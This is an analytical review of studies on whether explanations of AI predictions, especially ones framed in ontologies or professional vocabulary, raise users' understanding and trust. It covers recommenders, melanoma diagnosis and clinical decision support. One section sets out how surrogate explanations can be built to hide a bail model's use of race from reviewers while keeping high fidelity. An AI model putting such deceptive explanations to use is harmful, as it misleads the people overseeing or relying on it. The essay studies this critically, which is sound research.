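In support of their premise, Confalonieri and colleagues cite *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* by Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), a classic study of how people classify things. But the study supports a different claim, that one level in a hierarchy of everyday objects is more basic than the others, and this level isn't the most general. Noba's *Categories and Concepts*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of chairs, which people find a more natural category than furniture or desk chairs. Tversky and Hemenway describe the same pattern and mention that people can list very few attributes for broad categories such as furniture and vehicles.

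Moving from "desk chair" to "chair" should therefore make an explanation easier to understand, and moving from "chair" to "furniture" should make it harder. Trepan Reloaded favors the more general concept in both cases. Information gain prevents the most absurd results. For example, every loan applicant is an entity, so asking whether an applicant is an entity separates nobody and has a gain of zero, whatever its IC. The method also has to choose among features in the dataset, such as income and gender, which are mostly ordinary concepts already. This may be why the doubtful premise that more general concepts are easier to understand did no visible harm in the experiment. It is also uncertain how far findings about chairs apply to concepts like marital status.

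The easiest level also depends on the reader. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) found that experts classify things in their own field as quickly at the specific level as at the basic one. A cardiologist may find "typical angina" just as easy as "chest pain" and learn more from it. It would be better to say that explanations should use concepts the reader already knows. An ontology alone doesn't show which concepts those are, because it records how concepts relate and not who knows them.

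In their later paper, Confalonieri and Guizzardi propose using an ontology to adjust an explanation to its audience. In their example, a model predicts an 89% risk of a heart attack. The doctor's explanation mentions asymptomatic chest pain and an upsloping peak segment, a feature of a heart tracing. For a lay reader, the program replaces these two findings with "high blood pressure" and the 89% with "high".

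The example is only an illustration, but it also shows how simplification can go wrong. The replacement is valid in the example's small ontology because the ontology defines high blood pressure as the combination of those two findings. In medicine, blood pressure is a separate measurement, and a patient can have both findings with normal blood pressure. In that case, the lay reader would get an explanation that is easy to understand but false, and might cut down on salt unnecessarily. A program that simplifies explanations by moving up a hierarchy can therefore mislead users if the hierarchy's definitions are wrong.

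Confalonieri and Guizzardi are also more cautious about ontologies in general than the 2021 paper is. They write that ontologies, like decision trees and knowledge graphs, are not automatically easy for people to understand and may themselves need explaining. They list testing with users as an open challenge.

Two other user studies suggest that replacing specific concepts with their categories can backfire. For *Enhancing explanations in recommender systems with knowledge graphs*, Lully, Laublet and colleagues (2018) interviewed 30 people about recommendations for package tours from a French tour operator. Each person saw several explanations of the same recommendation. The baseline listed three things that the tour description mentioned, such as Saimaa. A second version replaced each one with a category from an ontology, such as "lakes of Finland", and a third gave both.

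The categories alone did slightly worse than the names alone, while the two together did better on most measures. This makes sense for someone who has never heard of Saimaa, because the category explains what sort of thing it is and the name makes it a particular place worth visiting. Lully and colleagues also chose the most specific category available because it carries more information, whereas Trepan Reloaded does the opposite. Even so, some hints were useless. Most people already know that Italy is a European country, and "populated places in Austria" gives them little reason to visit Vienna. The version that quoted whole sentences from the tour description also beat the baseline on every measure, without showing any categories.

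Barua, Widmer and Hitzler (2024), in *Concept Induction using LLMs*, tested ECII, a program that derives explanations from Wikipedia's hierarchy of categories. Participants saw two groups of photographs, each showing one type of scene, and chose which of two lists of seven concepts better described what only the first group had. Across 45 pairs of groups and 265 participants, people preferred human-written lists to ECII's 83% of the time, lists from the language model GPT-4 to ECII's 63% of the time, and human-written lists to GPT-4's 69% of the time. In an earlier study with the same photographs, participants had preferred ECII's lists only to semi-random ones.

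GPT-4 and ECII both worked from the names of objects in the photographs, but ECII could use only names that exactly matched a Wikipedia category, whereas GPT-4 could use any concept. Barua and colleagues also wrote their GPT-4 prompt to get concepts of medium generality, which is roughly the level that the work of Rosch and colleagues suggests is easiest to understand. Language models have improved greatly since then, so a current one would probably beat the category hierarchy by more. However, participants judged only how well a list of concepts fitted some photographs, and the study did not test whether the lists helped them understand a classifier.

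### Trust in recommender systems

The largest study that did measure trust is on recommender systems, which suggest films or products to users. In *Linked Open Data-based Explanations for Transparent Recommender Systems*, Musto, Narducci and colleagues (2018) generated explanations from DBpedia, a knowledge graph based on Wikipedia. A knowledge graph is a network of linked facts, such as that Christopher Nolan directed *Inception*. Their program looks for links between the recommended item and items the user already likes, and puts the best three links into a sentence.

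A study with 680 users compared two versions of the explanations. The basic version used direct properties, such as a shared director. The broader one could also use more general properties, such as films about psychiatry or films whose director won a particular award. Users rated from 1 to 5 whether the explanation had increased their trust in the system. They also rated how much they liked the recommendation, then watched a trailer, read an excerpt or listened to some songs, and rated the recommendation again. A small gap between the two ratings means the explanation gave users an accurate idea of the item.

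| | Trust, basic | Trust, broader | Rating gap, basic | Rating gap, broader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 3.39 | 3.55 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Books | 3.25 | 3.41 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Music | 3.25 | 3.46 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

The broader explanations raised trust by 0.16 to 0.21 points, a statistically significant increase in all three domains. The gap between the ratings got slightly worse for films and music and slightly better for books, but not significantly. So people trusted the system a little more but didn't clearly get better at judging what they would like. Agreement with the statement "I understood why this movie was recommended to me" and its equivalents for books and music rose by only 0.04 to 0.18 points, and these increases were not significant.

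The reason for the extra trust may not be generality. Musto and colleagues tested three recommendation methods, and the broader explanations affected trust differently in each:

- **Collaborative filtering** recommends what people with similar ratings liked. Trust rose significantly in all three domains, but the explanations also got longer. For books, the average number of properties went from 1.83 to 2.32, so users may simply have responded to getting more reasons.
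- **Personalised PageRank** follows links in a graph from the items a user likes. Here the number of properties hardly changed, which makes it a cleaner test of generality, and trust rose by 0.33 for films, 0.15 for books and 0.50 for music, all significantly.
- **A content-based method** matched descriptions of the items. The number of properties stayed about the same or fell a little, and trust fell by 0.07 to 0.21, though not significantly.

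The PageRank result is probably the best evidence that more general concepts can increase trust when an explanation stays the same length. The content-based result is a reason not to expect the same effect in every case. Musto and colleagues suggest that content-based recommendations already share many specific features with the items a user likes, so broader properties add little.

None of these explanations describes how the system chose the item. Musto and colleagues acknowledge that their program explains why a user might like an item, whichever method recommended it. Collaborative filtering doesn't use directors or awards, but the explanations for its recommendations could cite them. Users still rated these explanations between 3.0 and 3.6 out of 5, on average, for helping them understand why they got the recommendation. In the terms of this debate, the explanations were aligned but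 not faithful, and the extra trust came from reasons that the system may never have used. This hardly matters for a film recommendation, where a user mostly needs a plausible reason to watch the film, but it would matter much more for a loan.

The study also had no group without explanations. For that comparison, it relied on *ExpLOD* (Musto, Narducci and colleagues, 2016), an earlier experiment by the same researchers in which 308 people tried a previous version of the program. That version's explanations did better than ones that ignored the user's tastes and ones that cited an item's popularity. These alternatives were fairly weak, and the comparison tests personal relevance as much as the use of a knowledge graph.

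### Later tests and replications

There is little recent evidence, and apparently nobody has independently replicated the 2021 experiment. *TREPAN Reloaded* (Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues, 2020) is a conference paper about the same experiment. The 2021 article extends its analysis and adds the comparison and empowerment tasks. The strongest result in favour of ontologies therefore comes from a single group of 63 people. Other researchers could repeat the experiment fairly easily, since the data, the analysis and the questionnaires are public.

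*OCCAM* (2026) avoids one weakness of the 2021 experiment. A language model wrote reports about which concepts an image classifier relied on, and in one condition it received the same evidence organised as an ontology, so any advantage for the ontology couldn't come from leaving evidence out. Human and language-model judges rated how well the images supported each report on a scale from 1 to 5, and the reports that used the ontology scored highest with both.

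But the researchers included the human judges mainly to check the language models' ratings, and they warn against treating the result as a formal user study. The program also builds its ontology from the classifier's behaviour rather than from a field's own account of its concepts. The judges read finished reports, and the ontology may have helped the language model organise its evidence, which is useful but different from helping a person understand an explanation. Apart from some work with clinicians, nobody seems to have tested whether ontology-based explanations make people better at noticing when the model is wrong.

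## The case that professionals trust systems that explain themselves in professional terms

Researchers studied how professionals respond to explanations from computers long before neural networks became common. Much of the early work was on expert systems, programs that reach conclusions by applying if-then rules collected from specialists. An expert system can easily list the rules it applied, but the list doesn't include the reasons behind those rules.

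*The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (Ye and Johnson, 1995) tested whether those reasons matter. Twenty practising auditors evaluated the output of a simulated auditing system that offered three types of explanation: traces, justifications and strategies. Suppose such a system concludes that a company has set aside too little money to cover bills its customers may never pay. A trace would list the rules behind the conclusion, such as one that applies when more than 10% of bills are three months late. A justification would give the reason for the rule, which is that the longer a customer takes to pay, the less likely the company is to be paid at all. A strategy explanation would describe the system's overall plan, such as checking the largest debts first.

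The explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their attitudes the most. This is early support for grounding explanations in domain knowledge, since justifications consist almost entirely of it. But the result is also slightly worrying, because justifications probably had the least to do with the computation. A trace records what the program did, whereas a justification gives a specialist's reason for accepting a rule, and a program can usually apply the rule just as well without that reason.

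Gregor and Benbasat (1999), in *Explanations from intelligent systems*, reviewed the theory behind such results. They drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, in which a claim needs evidence and a reason why the evidence supports it. They expected explanations that supply this reason to be more persuasive and increase trust and agreement. They also expected people to ignore explanations that take too much effort to get.

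Ye and Johnson thought their findings would hold in other fields where decisions depend on judgment, have serious consequences and are hard to check. Medicine fits this description fairly well. However, a persuasive reason is also most dangerous in such a field, because people may not find out for a long time that the conclusion was wrong. The experiment measured how much the auditors' beliefs changed, but not whether they were right to change them.

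### What clinicians say they want

Recent interviews suggest that clinicians also look for reasons they recognise. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, studied 16 HIV care providers in South Carolina, including doctors, pharmacists and social workers. Participants thought aloud while using a prototype that displays a patient's risk of treatment failure. Those with clinical roles tended to look first for the viral load (the amount of virus in the blood) and the count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, because they rely on these numbers themselves. Wu and colleagues conclude that trust depended on whether the tool showed the variables clinicians already use to judge risk. Participants also wanted the model to account for homelessness, insurance and family support, as they do.

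Some of them had little interest in explanations for their own sake. One would open the explanation only if the predicted risk differed from their own estimate. Another already used the viral load as a risk score and wanted suggestions for what to do. A third would use the explanation to choose what to fix, so if half of a patient's risk came from a lack of transport, they would address transport first. This plan is sensible if the explanation describes the patient's situation and not just the model. But a model could give transport a lot of weight only because people without it tend to have other problems too, in which case arranging lifts to the clinic might do little.

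*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 57 clinicians at a hospital group in Atlanta, most of them in emergency and intensive care. It found that 79% agreed that understanding how an AI produces its outputs increases their trust. When asked what matters for introducing such a tool, 84% rated alignment with clinical judgment as important, though slightly more (91%) rated avoiding disruption to their work as important. But the same share who linked understanding to trust, 79%, also agreed that overreliance on AI puts patients at risk.

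The researchers also interviewed 11 clinicians. Seven preferred an alert with a full explanation and a link to the supporting study over a short recommendation, though the two alerts differed in more than one way. An emergency physician said of an opaque model that "it needs to at least make logical sense". Trust also depended on the patient. In the survey, 75% would trust AI advice for a stable patient on a ward, but only 44% would for a critically ill patient in intensive care.

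These answers are good evidence of what clinicians want from a system, but weaker evidence of what would make them trust it. Of the 57 people in the survey, 35 had never used AI in clinical practice, so they were largely predicting their own reactions. The HIV prototype was a static display, and the researchers had set its risk levels by hand. "Alignment with clinical judgment" could mean either that the system should reason as a doctor does or that it should agree with the doctor, which would make it useless whenever the doctor is wrong. In a study by Nagendran and colleagues, intensive-care doctors' ratings of explanations were unrelated to how closely they followed the advice.

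### How the melanoma system learned dermatologists' terms

The most direct test of professional terms is the melanoma study by Chanda and colleagues, published in final form in January 2024. To teach the system which signs to look for, 14 dermatologists annotated 3,611 images of 1,981 lesions. Knowing each lesion's biopsy-confirmed diagnosis, they chose the signs that explained it from the prepared list and outlined where each sign was. One dermatologist annotated every image, and the other 13 covered between 200 and 300 lesions each. If two dermatologists chose different signs for a lesion, the researchers kept both sets.

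The researchers then trained a network to minimise two kinds of error at once:

total error = error in detecting signs + 10 × error in location

The location error is 1 minus the average overlap between the network's heat map for a sign and the region that the dermatologists outlined. The network is therefore meant to learn which signs are present and to detect them where a dermatologist would look. It classifies a lesion as melanoma if it detects at least two melanoma signs.

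Using professional terms didn't make the system less accurate. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of melanomas and moles it classified correctly) was 81%, compared with 80% for an ordinary classifier with the same type of network. This matters because people often assume that a readable model must be less accurate.

Chanda and colleagues also found that their system's heat maps were 35.9 times as strong inside the lesion as outside it, compared with 4.1 times for the ordinary classifier. They take this as a sign that their system depends less on irrelevant features such as skin markings, which are mostly outside the lesion. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because they had trained the system to keep its heat maps inside the dermatologists' outlines. In a more independent test, they scrambled the pixels that the heat map marked as important and measured how much the output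 changed. They conclude from this test that the system's explanations remained faithful.

In the later study, the system's signs matched the clinicians' about as well as the clinicians' signs matched one another's. The average Sørensen-Dice overlap was 0.27 between the system and a clinician, and 0.28 between two clinicians looking at the same image. Both figures are low, so dermatologists apparently disagree a good deal about which words from their shared vocabulary fit a particular lesion.

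The overlap was higher when both the system and the clinician diagnosed melanoma (0.46) than when both diagnosed a mole (0.23). For moles, the system's most common explanation was "melanoma simulator", meaning a mole that looks like a melanoma. One annotator had chosen this label for most of the moles, and many clinicians disagreed with it. The explanation came from the official list, but it mostly reflected one dermatologist's habit. It is also a weak reason, because it gives the conclusion (this is a mole) without a sign that a colleague could check.

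### The reader study

Chanda and colleagues ran a reader study, in which clinicians diagnose a fixed set of images under different conditions. It was completed by 116 people: 82 board-certified dermatologists, 33 doctors training in dermatology and one specialist nurse. Each looked at 15 images, one of them a repeat, on three occasions at least two weeks apart between July and December 2022.

The clinicians first worked without AI and marked the signs they saw, using the same list as the system. They then saw the same images with the system's diagnosis, and finally also with the signs it had detected and outlines showing where those signs were. In the last two rounds, they also rated their trust in each of the system's diagnoses from 1 to 10.

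| | No AI | Answer only | Answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the system | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the system was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Average confidence in own diagnosis (1 to 10) | – | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Average trust in the system's diagnosis (1 to 10) | – | 6.7 | 7.0 |

The system's answer alone accounts for most of the improvement in accuracy. Adding the explanation raised accuracy by another 0.9 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.34). With the explanation, 52 clinicians did better than with the answer alone, 34 did worse and 30 did the same.

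Agreement with the system rose significantly, by 2.4 points. When the system was wrong, agreement rose by 4.8 points on average, but the confidence interval runs from −1.2 to 10.9, so the true effect could be zero or quite large. The estimate is imprecise because each clinician saw only about three wrong answers. A rough calculation from the other figures suggests that acceptance of right answers rose from about 80% to 82%, and that the gap between how often clinicians accepted right and wrong answers shrank from about 17 points to 14. These results show no sign that the explanations helped clinicians distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

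Chanda and colleagues report that explanations increased trust by 17.5% and confidence by 12.3%, but the changes in the averages look much smaller. The trust figures in the table, which combine the paper's separate averages for certain and uncertain predictions, rose by about a quarter of a point, or 3.5%. Another pair of averages in the paper implies a rise closer to half a point, or 7%. Average confidence rose by about a quarter of a point.

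The larger percentages probably come from averaging the percentage changes for individual images, a method that favours increases. If one rating goes from 2 to 4 and another from 4 to 2, the changes are +100% and −50%, which average to +25% even though the average rating is the same as before. The increase in trust is probably real, but it seems better described as a quarter to half a point out of ten than as 17.5%. The test also treated 1,714 ratings as independent, although each clinician gave about 15 of them, so the result is less certain than the very low p-value suggests.

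Trust depended much more on whether the clinician agreed with the diagnosis. Across both conditions with AI, average trust was 7.55 when the clinician and the system gave the same diagnosis and 4.8 when they didn't. Trust could also have affected agreement, since a clinician who trusts the system may adopt its diagnosis. But when clinicians rate their trust in a particular diagnosis, they seem to be largely rating whether they think it is correct, so an explanation can have little effect on the rating unless it changes their minds about the diagnosis.

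The clinicians' trust also did not vary with the system's certainty. Each explanation showed them whether the system had found strong or only weak evidence for a sign. Average trust was 6.95 when the system had strong evidence for at least one sign and 6.96 when it had strong evidence for none. If the labels were informative, calibrated trust should have been lower in the uncertain cases. The clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses was lower in those cases, as expected, but only slightly (7.69 against 7.82).

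### Did the professional terms raise trust?

Every clinician saw the system's answers without explanations before seeing the explanations. By the final round, they had already worked through the same images twice and used the system once, and people often become more comfortable with a tool after using it. A second group that got only the answers both times would have shown how much trust rises without explanations. The first round may also have made the explanations more useful, because it gave everyone practice with the system's list of signs.

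The participants could also probably guess what the researchers hoped to find, since they worked first without AI, then with AI, and then with AI that gave explanations. Chanda and colleagues offered them credit as collaborators on the paper instead of payment. These conditions may not have affected their ratings, but trust scores are easier to inflate than diagnostic accuracy.

The labels for strong and weak evidence appeared only with the explanations, so the two conditions also differed in whether they displayed certainty. The labels are unlikely to have raised trust just by being reassuring, since trust rose at least as much for the uncertain predictions (from 6.67 to 6.96) as for the certain ones (from 6.74 to 6.95). But clinicians might have appreciated seeing the system's uncertainty at all, and the study can't separate that from their reaction to the signs.

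The biggest problem is that no participant saw an explanation outside the ontology, such as an ordinary heat map without named signs, so any explanation might have raised trust as much. Chanda and colleagues also acknowledge that the effect of the named signs can't be separated from that of the outlines.

The best evidence about the terms themselves is a correlation within the study. If professionals trust a system because they recognise their own reasoning, they should trust it more when it lists the signs that they marked in the first round. Chanda and colleagues tested this on cases where the clinician and the system gave the same diagnosis. The correlation between overlap in signs and trust was 0.087 for all lesions, 0.23 for melanomas and −0.1 for moles. Squaring these figures shows that overlap was associated with less than 1% of the variation in trust rankings overall, and about 5%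 for melanomas. The researchers suggest that the correlation may be missing for moles because of the unpopular "melanoma simulator" label.

They also checked whether typical cases might produce both more overlap and more trust, even if clinicians ignored the explanations. If so, overlap should also correlate with the trust that clinicians reported in the answer-only round, before they had seen the system's signs. The correlation was −0.05 and not significant, which suggests that reading the signs made a difference. However, the check combined melanomas with moles, so textbook melanomas may still inspire trust with or without an explanation.

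If shared reasoning does raise trust, a clinician who overlooks a sign may also trust the system more when it has overlooked the same one. Chanda and colleagues mention an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, on tasks such as guessing ages from photographs, in which people saw a machine as more accurate and useful if its mistakes resembled human ones. A system whose weaknesses differ from its user's would be the better safeguard, but it may be harder to trust.

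*Fool Me Once?* (2024) describes a study design that could help settle the matter in medical imaging. It compares text explanations, heat maps and a combination of the two, and both the AI's predictions and its explanations can be wrong. A similar study of the melanoma list would also need a group that saw explanations in terms dermatologists don't use. Comparable reader studies in radiology and pathology seem scarce, so most of the evidence on specialist terms comes from a single dermatology task.

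A vocabulary that is familiar to a field as a whole can still be unfamiliar to many of the people working in it. Dermatologists have two vocabularies for what they see through a magnifying skin scope, one metaphorical and one descriptive, and Chanda and colleagues warn that choosing either could alienate some users. In their study, clinicians with more experience of these scopes gained slightly more accuracy from the explanations (a correlation of 0.2). After the explanations were added, accuracy fell most in the group that rarely used the scopes.

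### What the eye-tracking study added

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) recorded where dermatologists looked while they used an updated version of the system. The analysis of accuracy included 76 dermatologists. A webcam tracked the gaze of 51 of them at their own computers, and the other 25 wore a more precise eye-tracking device. Each diagnosed 16 images, half of them melanomas, first with the system's answer alone and at least two weeks later with explanations.

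Average balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a little less than half an image per dermatologist, and this time the increase was significant (p = 0.013). Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.0% in the webcam group and from 84.0% to 86.3% in the smaller group with the device, where the change wasn't significant. Years of experience as a dermatologist made no difference to the benefit.

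This result favors explanations more than the earlier one did, though both are compatible with a small improvement. The researchers suggest several reasons for the difference. The new system was more accurate, and it showed only the explanation it was most confident about. The dermatologists also only had to diagnose, whereas the earlier participants had to rate their trust and confidence for every image as well.

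But the order was the same as before, with answers first and explanations second, so practice could again account for part of the gain. Chanda and colleagues cite research, mostly from radiology, finding that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have already seen. This makes it less likely that the dermatologists remembered particular lesions. They may still have become more used to the task or paid more attention the second time, and the researchers list attention among the study's limitations.

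The system had also changed in a way that matters for faithfulness. In the earlier version, the detected signs determined the diagnosis. The new version, which improved accuracy, has separate outputs for the signs and the diagnosis, which allowed the researchers to train it on images that nobody had annotated. Both outputs use the same underlying network, so they are probably related, but the diagnosis no longer has to follow from the signs. A dermatologist would see much the same explanation on the screen in either case.

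The eye trackers counted fixations, moments when the eyes rest on one point for a fraction of a second. Researchers often treat a higher count as a sign of mental effort.

| Average fixations per image | Answer only | Answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist agreed with the system | 14.2 | 16.7 |
| Dermatologist disagreed with the system | 19.6 | 22.7 |

Dermatologists made a little over a third more fixations when they disagreed with the system, with or without explanations. This fits the comment by the HIV clinician who would open an explanation only in cases of disagreement. Explanations didn't save the dermatologists any visual effort. They added about three fixations per image whether or not the dermatologist agreed, which may be because there was more on the screen to look at.

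The figures also count dermatologists who doubted the system's answer and then gave in as having agreed. The dermatologists saw that answer together with the image, so the researchers recorded only a final diagnosis. In cases where the system was wrong, the researchers found no significant difference between the two conditions, so there is no evidence that explanations made people look harder at its mistakes.

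There is little reason to think that the explanations helped more with difficult lesions. With the answer alone, images that the dermatologists disagreed about attracted slightly more fixations (a correlation of 0.14). With explanations, the correlation was only 0.01, which seems to suggest that they made hard cases easier, but it was 0.13 both among the people using webcams and among those with the device. The correlation probably disappears when the two groups are combined because the device recorded more than twice as many fixations per image as the webcams did.

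Chanda and colleagues did not report trust ratings in this study, so the study can't confirm the earlier increase in trust. In both studies, half the test images showed melanomas, whereas most lesions seen in a clinic are harmless. A dermatologist who sees melanoma signs listed for one lesion after another may react to them differently from one who sees them twice a week.

### Advice-taking without more stated trust

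An Italian experiment found almost the opposite. Explanations changed what clinicians did but not how much they said they trusted the system. In *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022) used a neural network that predicts a patient's future diagnoses from their medical history. Their program for explaining its predictions, Doctor XAI, relies on the International Classification of Diseases, a standard hierarchy that gives each diagnosis a code and groups it under broader categories.

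In 2023, Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues, in *Co-design of human-centered, explainable AI for clinical decision support*, described how the program uses this hierarchy. It begins by finding real patients with similar histories. To compare two diagnoses, it looks for the narrowest category that contains both:

similarity = 2*d* / (*a* + *b* + 2*d*)

Here *d* is the number of steps from that category to the top of the hierarchy, and *a* and *b* are the numbers of steps from each diagnosis up to the category. Codes 276.1 and 276.2 belong directly to category 276, disorders of fluid and acid balance, which is three steps from the top. Their similarity is 6 / (1 + 1 + 6) = 0.75. Two diagnoses that have nothing in common except being diseases get 0. A comparison that ignored the hierarchy would treat a broken hand as no more similar to a broken wrist than to food poisoning.

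The program then creates artificial patients by deleting whole groups of related diagnoses from these histories. One patient in the paper has seven codes, which would allow 128 combinations of deletions, most of them medically uninformative. Grouping the codes into three categories reduces the combinations to eight. The network makes a prediction for each artificial patient, and the program trains a small decision tree to imitate those predictions. The explanation comes from the real patient's path through the tree. The tree is therefore a surrogate model for a small neighbourhood of patients, and the ontology affects which examples it learns from.

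In the 2022 experiment, 28 healthcare workers, including 20 nurses and five doctors, estimated the chance that a patient would soon have a heart attack, then saw the system's prediction and gave a second estimate. Each person did this for two patients, once with the prediction alone and once with an added explanation that highlighted the relevant diagnoses in the patient's history. Unlike the melanoma studies, this one varied the order of the two conditions, so practice is not an obvious reason for the result.

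The median weight of advice was 0 without an explanation and 0.31 with one (p = 0.002), so at least half of the participants ignored the bare prediction. With an explanation, a typical participant who started at 40% would have moved to about 59%, since the system's prediction counted as 100%. But the two versions did not differ significantly in how much people said they trusted them (p = 0.88), how confident people became or whether they intended to use them, so a hospital that relied on a questionnaire would have missed the explanations' effect.

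Panigutti and colleagues interpret the change in estimates as implicit trust, and their later paper describes its user study as evidence that explanations increase trust. But the explanation pointed to real conditions in the patient's record, so a nurse who had overlooked one of them might raise the estimate because of the condition itself, without trusting the system's prediction. The explanation would still be valuable, and this could also explain why the trust ratings stayed the same.

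The participants' comments suggest that the explanation did not persuade them. When they saw only the prediction, 54% asked for an explanation, but most were dissatisfied with the one they got. A 24-year-old doctor had expected it to make the decision easier but found that it took a lot of time to interpret. Gregor and Benbasat would presumably have predicted this reaction. People who rated the explanation highly tended to trust the system more (a correlation of 0.77), but someone who likes a system in general may rate everything about it highly.

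As in the melanoma studies, no group saw an explanation that ignored medical knowledge, so the effect may not depend on the ontology. The researchers also included only patients whose heart attacks the network had correctly predicted. Moving towards its advice was therefore always an improvement, and the experiment can't show whether the same explanations would have moved the nurses and doctors just as far towards a wrong prediction.

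## The case that familiar explanations persuade whether or not they are true

Users can usually tell whether an explanation fits what they know, but not whether it accurately describes how the model works. Some researchers therefore think people judge a model by how well its explanation fits their knowledge. If so, a familiar explanation will raise trust even when it misdescribes how the model reached its answer. The studies of melanoma and heart attacks can't settle this, because the researchers never deliberately gave clinicians a familiar but inaccurate explanation of the model.

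### A bail model that used race

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, gave law students explanations of this kind. Their model was for bail decisions, which determine whether a defendant is released until trial. It learned from the records of about 32,000 US defendants to classify people as risky (likely to flee or commit another crime) or not, and it was right 83% of the time.

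Lakkaraju and Bastani first asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use and which it should ignore. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students most wanted. One of its rules classified Black men who paid no rent as risky.

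The model was a short list of if-then rules, so the researchers could show it to people. They also made three surrogate models in the same format. Each of 41 students saw either the model or one of the surrogates, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
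|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate with neither pair | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate with both pairs | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate with only the approved pair | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so 9.1% is presumably one person out of 11. The gap between 9% and 88% is still far too large to be chance, but the gap between 70% and 88% could easily come from one or two people. The experiment is therefore good evidence that hiding race and gender raised trust, and weak evidence that adding approved reasons raised it further. The students' written comments also dealt mainly with whether race and gender appeared.

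High fidelity did not prevent the deception because race is correlated with other facts about a defendant, such as where they live. Rules that omit race can therefore reproduce most of the predictions of a model that uses it. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with an extreme case in which two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, are always equal. If the model predicts "risky" whenever *x*₂ ≥ 0 and the surrogate does so whenever *x*₁ ≥ 0, fidelity is 100%, even though the surrogate omits the only feature the model uses.

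Real correlations are looser, so they also give a condition under which a misleading surrogate must exist:

*e* + 2*r* + *a* ≤ *t*

Here *e* is how often the best unrestricted surrogate disagrees with the original model, and *r* is how often the best substitute model that avoids the prohibited features disagrees with the original model. The term *a* is the fidelity lost by also keeping those features out of the substitute's surrogate, and *t* is the disagreement that users will tolerate. If *e* and *r* are each 1% and *a* is 0.5%, the total is 3.5%, so anyone who accepts 95% fidelity (*t* = 5%) can be misled.

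Changing a defendant's race and nothing else could expose the deception, because the model's answer might change while the surrogate's could not. A fidelity score doesn't include this test, because researchers calculate it on real defendants, whose features remain correlated. Lakkaraju and Bastani tried something similar by letting the six students who had not taken part in the main experiment ask how the model treated people of different races or genders. Only one of the six trusted it. The group is tiny, but the result suggests that students in the main experiment trusted the model because they lacked information, not because they were indifferent.

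The researchers designed the surrogates to mislead. Ordinary explanation methods aren't designed to do that, but they can leave out the same information by accident. Trepan Reloaded excludes any feature that its ontology doesn't cover, so if the ontology had no concept of race, the tree would omit race too. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) adds that so many explanations of one model are defensible that a company can pick a convenient one without optimising for deception.

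A smaller concern is that the participants had already taken the survey about which facts a model should use. This may have made them look more closely for race and gender.

### Varying alignment and faithfulness separately

The misleading surrogates hid a reason that people found offensive. Han and colleagues studied a more neutral case, in which an explanation highlights the right or wrong part of a picture. They recruited 22 computer science students and 22 doctors for three tasks, and taught some groups how to do them:

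- **Male and female monarch butterflies:** the students got a short lesson and the doctors did not, so the students were the experts.
- **Monarch and viceroy butterflies:** both groups got a lesson.
- **Pneumonia and collapsed lung on chest X-rays:** nobody got a lesson, so the doctors were the experts.

Each task had four images. Participants classified each image themselves, then saw an explanation of a model's prediction and rated whether they would recommend the model, from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). The researchers told participants that a different model was used for each image and that every model was 97% accurate.

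Each explanation consisted of a highlighted region and a faithfulness score. An aligned highlight might cover the black spots on a male monarch's hindwings. The score was supposed to be the share of slightly altered images on which a simple stand-in model gave about the same output as the real one. It was very high (such as 0.95) for faithful explanations and very low (such as 0.05) for unfaithful ones. Each task included all four combinations of aligned or unaligned highlights and high or low scores.

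The table gives the average change in trust for the two tasks with both experts and lay people. An asterisk marks the results that Han and colleagues counted as significant.

| | Doctors, X-rays (expert) | Students, X-rays (lay) | Students, butterfly sex (expert) | Doctors, butterfly sex (lay) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of alignment, faithful explanation | 1.81* | 0.23 | 1.50* | −0.10 |
| Effect of alignment, unfaithful explanation | 1.11* | 0.00 | 1.05* | 0.25 |
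| Effect of faithfulness, aligned explanation | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Effect of faithfulness, unaligned explanation | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.80* |

The doctors' 1.81 is defensible. If a faithful explanation highlights the wrong part of the lung, the model is probably looking there, and a doctor should trust the model less. The 1.11 is harder to defend, because an explanation with a faithfulness score of 0.05 gives almost no information about the model, so the region it highlights shouldn't matter. One doctor wrote that the heat maps were "more important than any F value stats", meaning the faithfulness scores.

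The doctors may not have ignored faithfulness entirely. When the explanation was aligned, a high faithfulness score raised their trust by 0.82, with a p-value of 0.0026. This narrowly missed the significance threshold, which the researchers had made stricter because they ran 36 tests. The doctors apparently trusted a sensible explanation more when it was also faithful, while an odd one put them off whether or not it was faithful.

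The paper gives the threshold as 0.0001, but this must be an error. Dividing 0.05 by 36 gives about 0.0014, which fits the results marked as significant. The error matters because the doctors' 1.11, with a p-value of about 0.0002, is significant only under the correct threshold.

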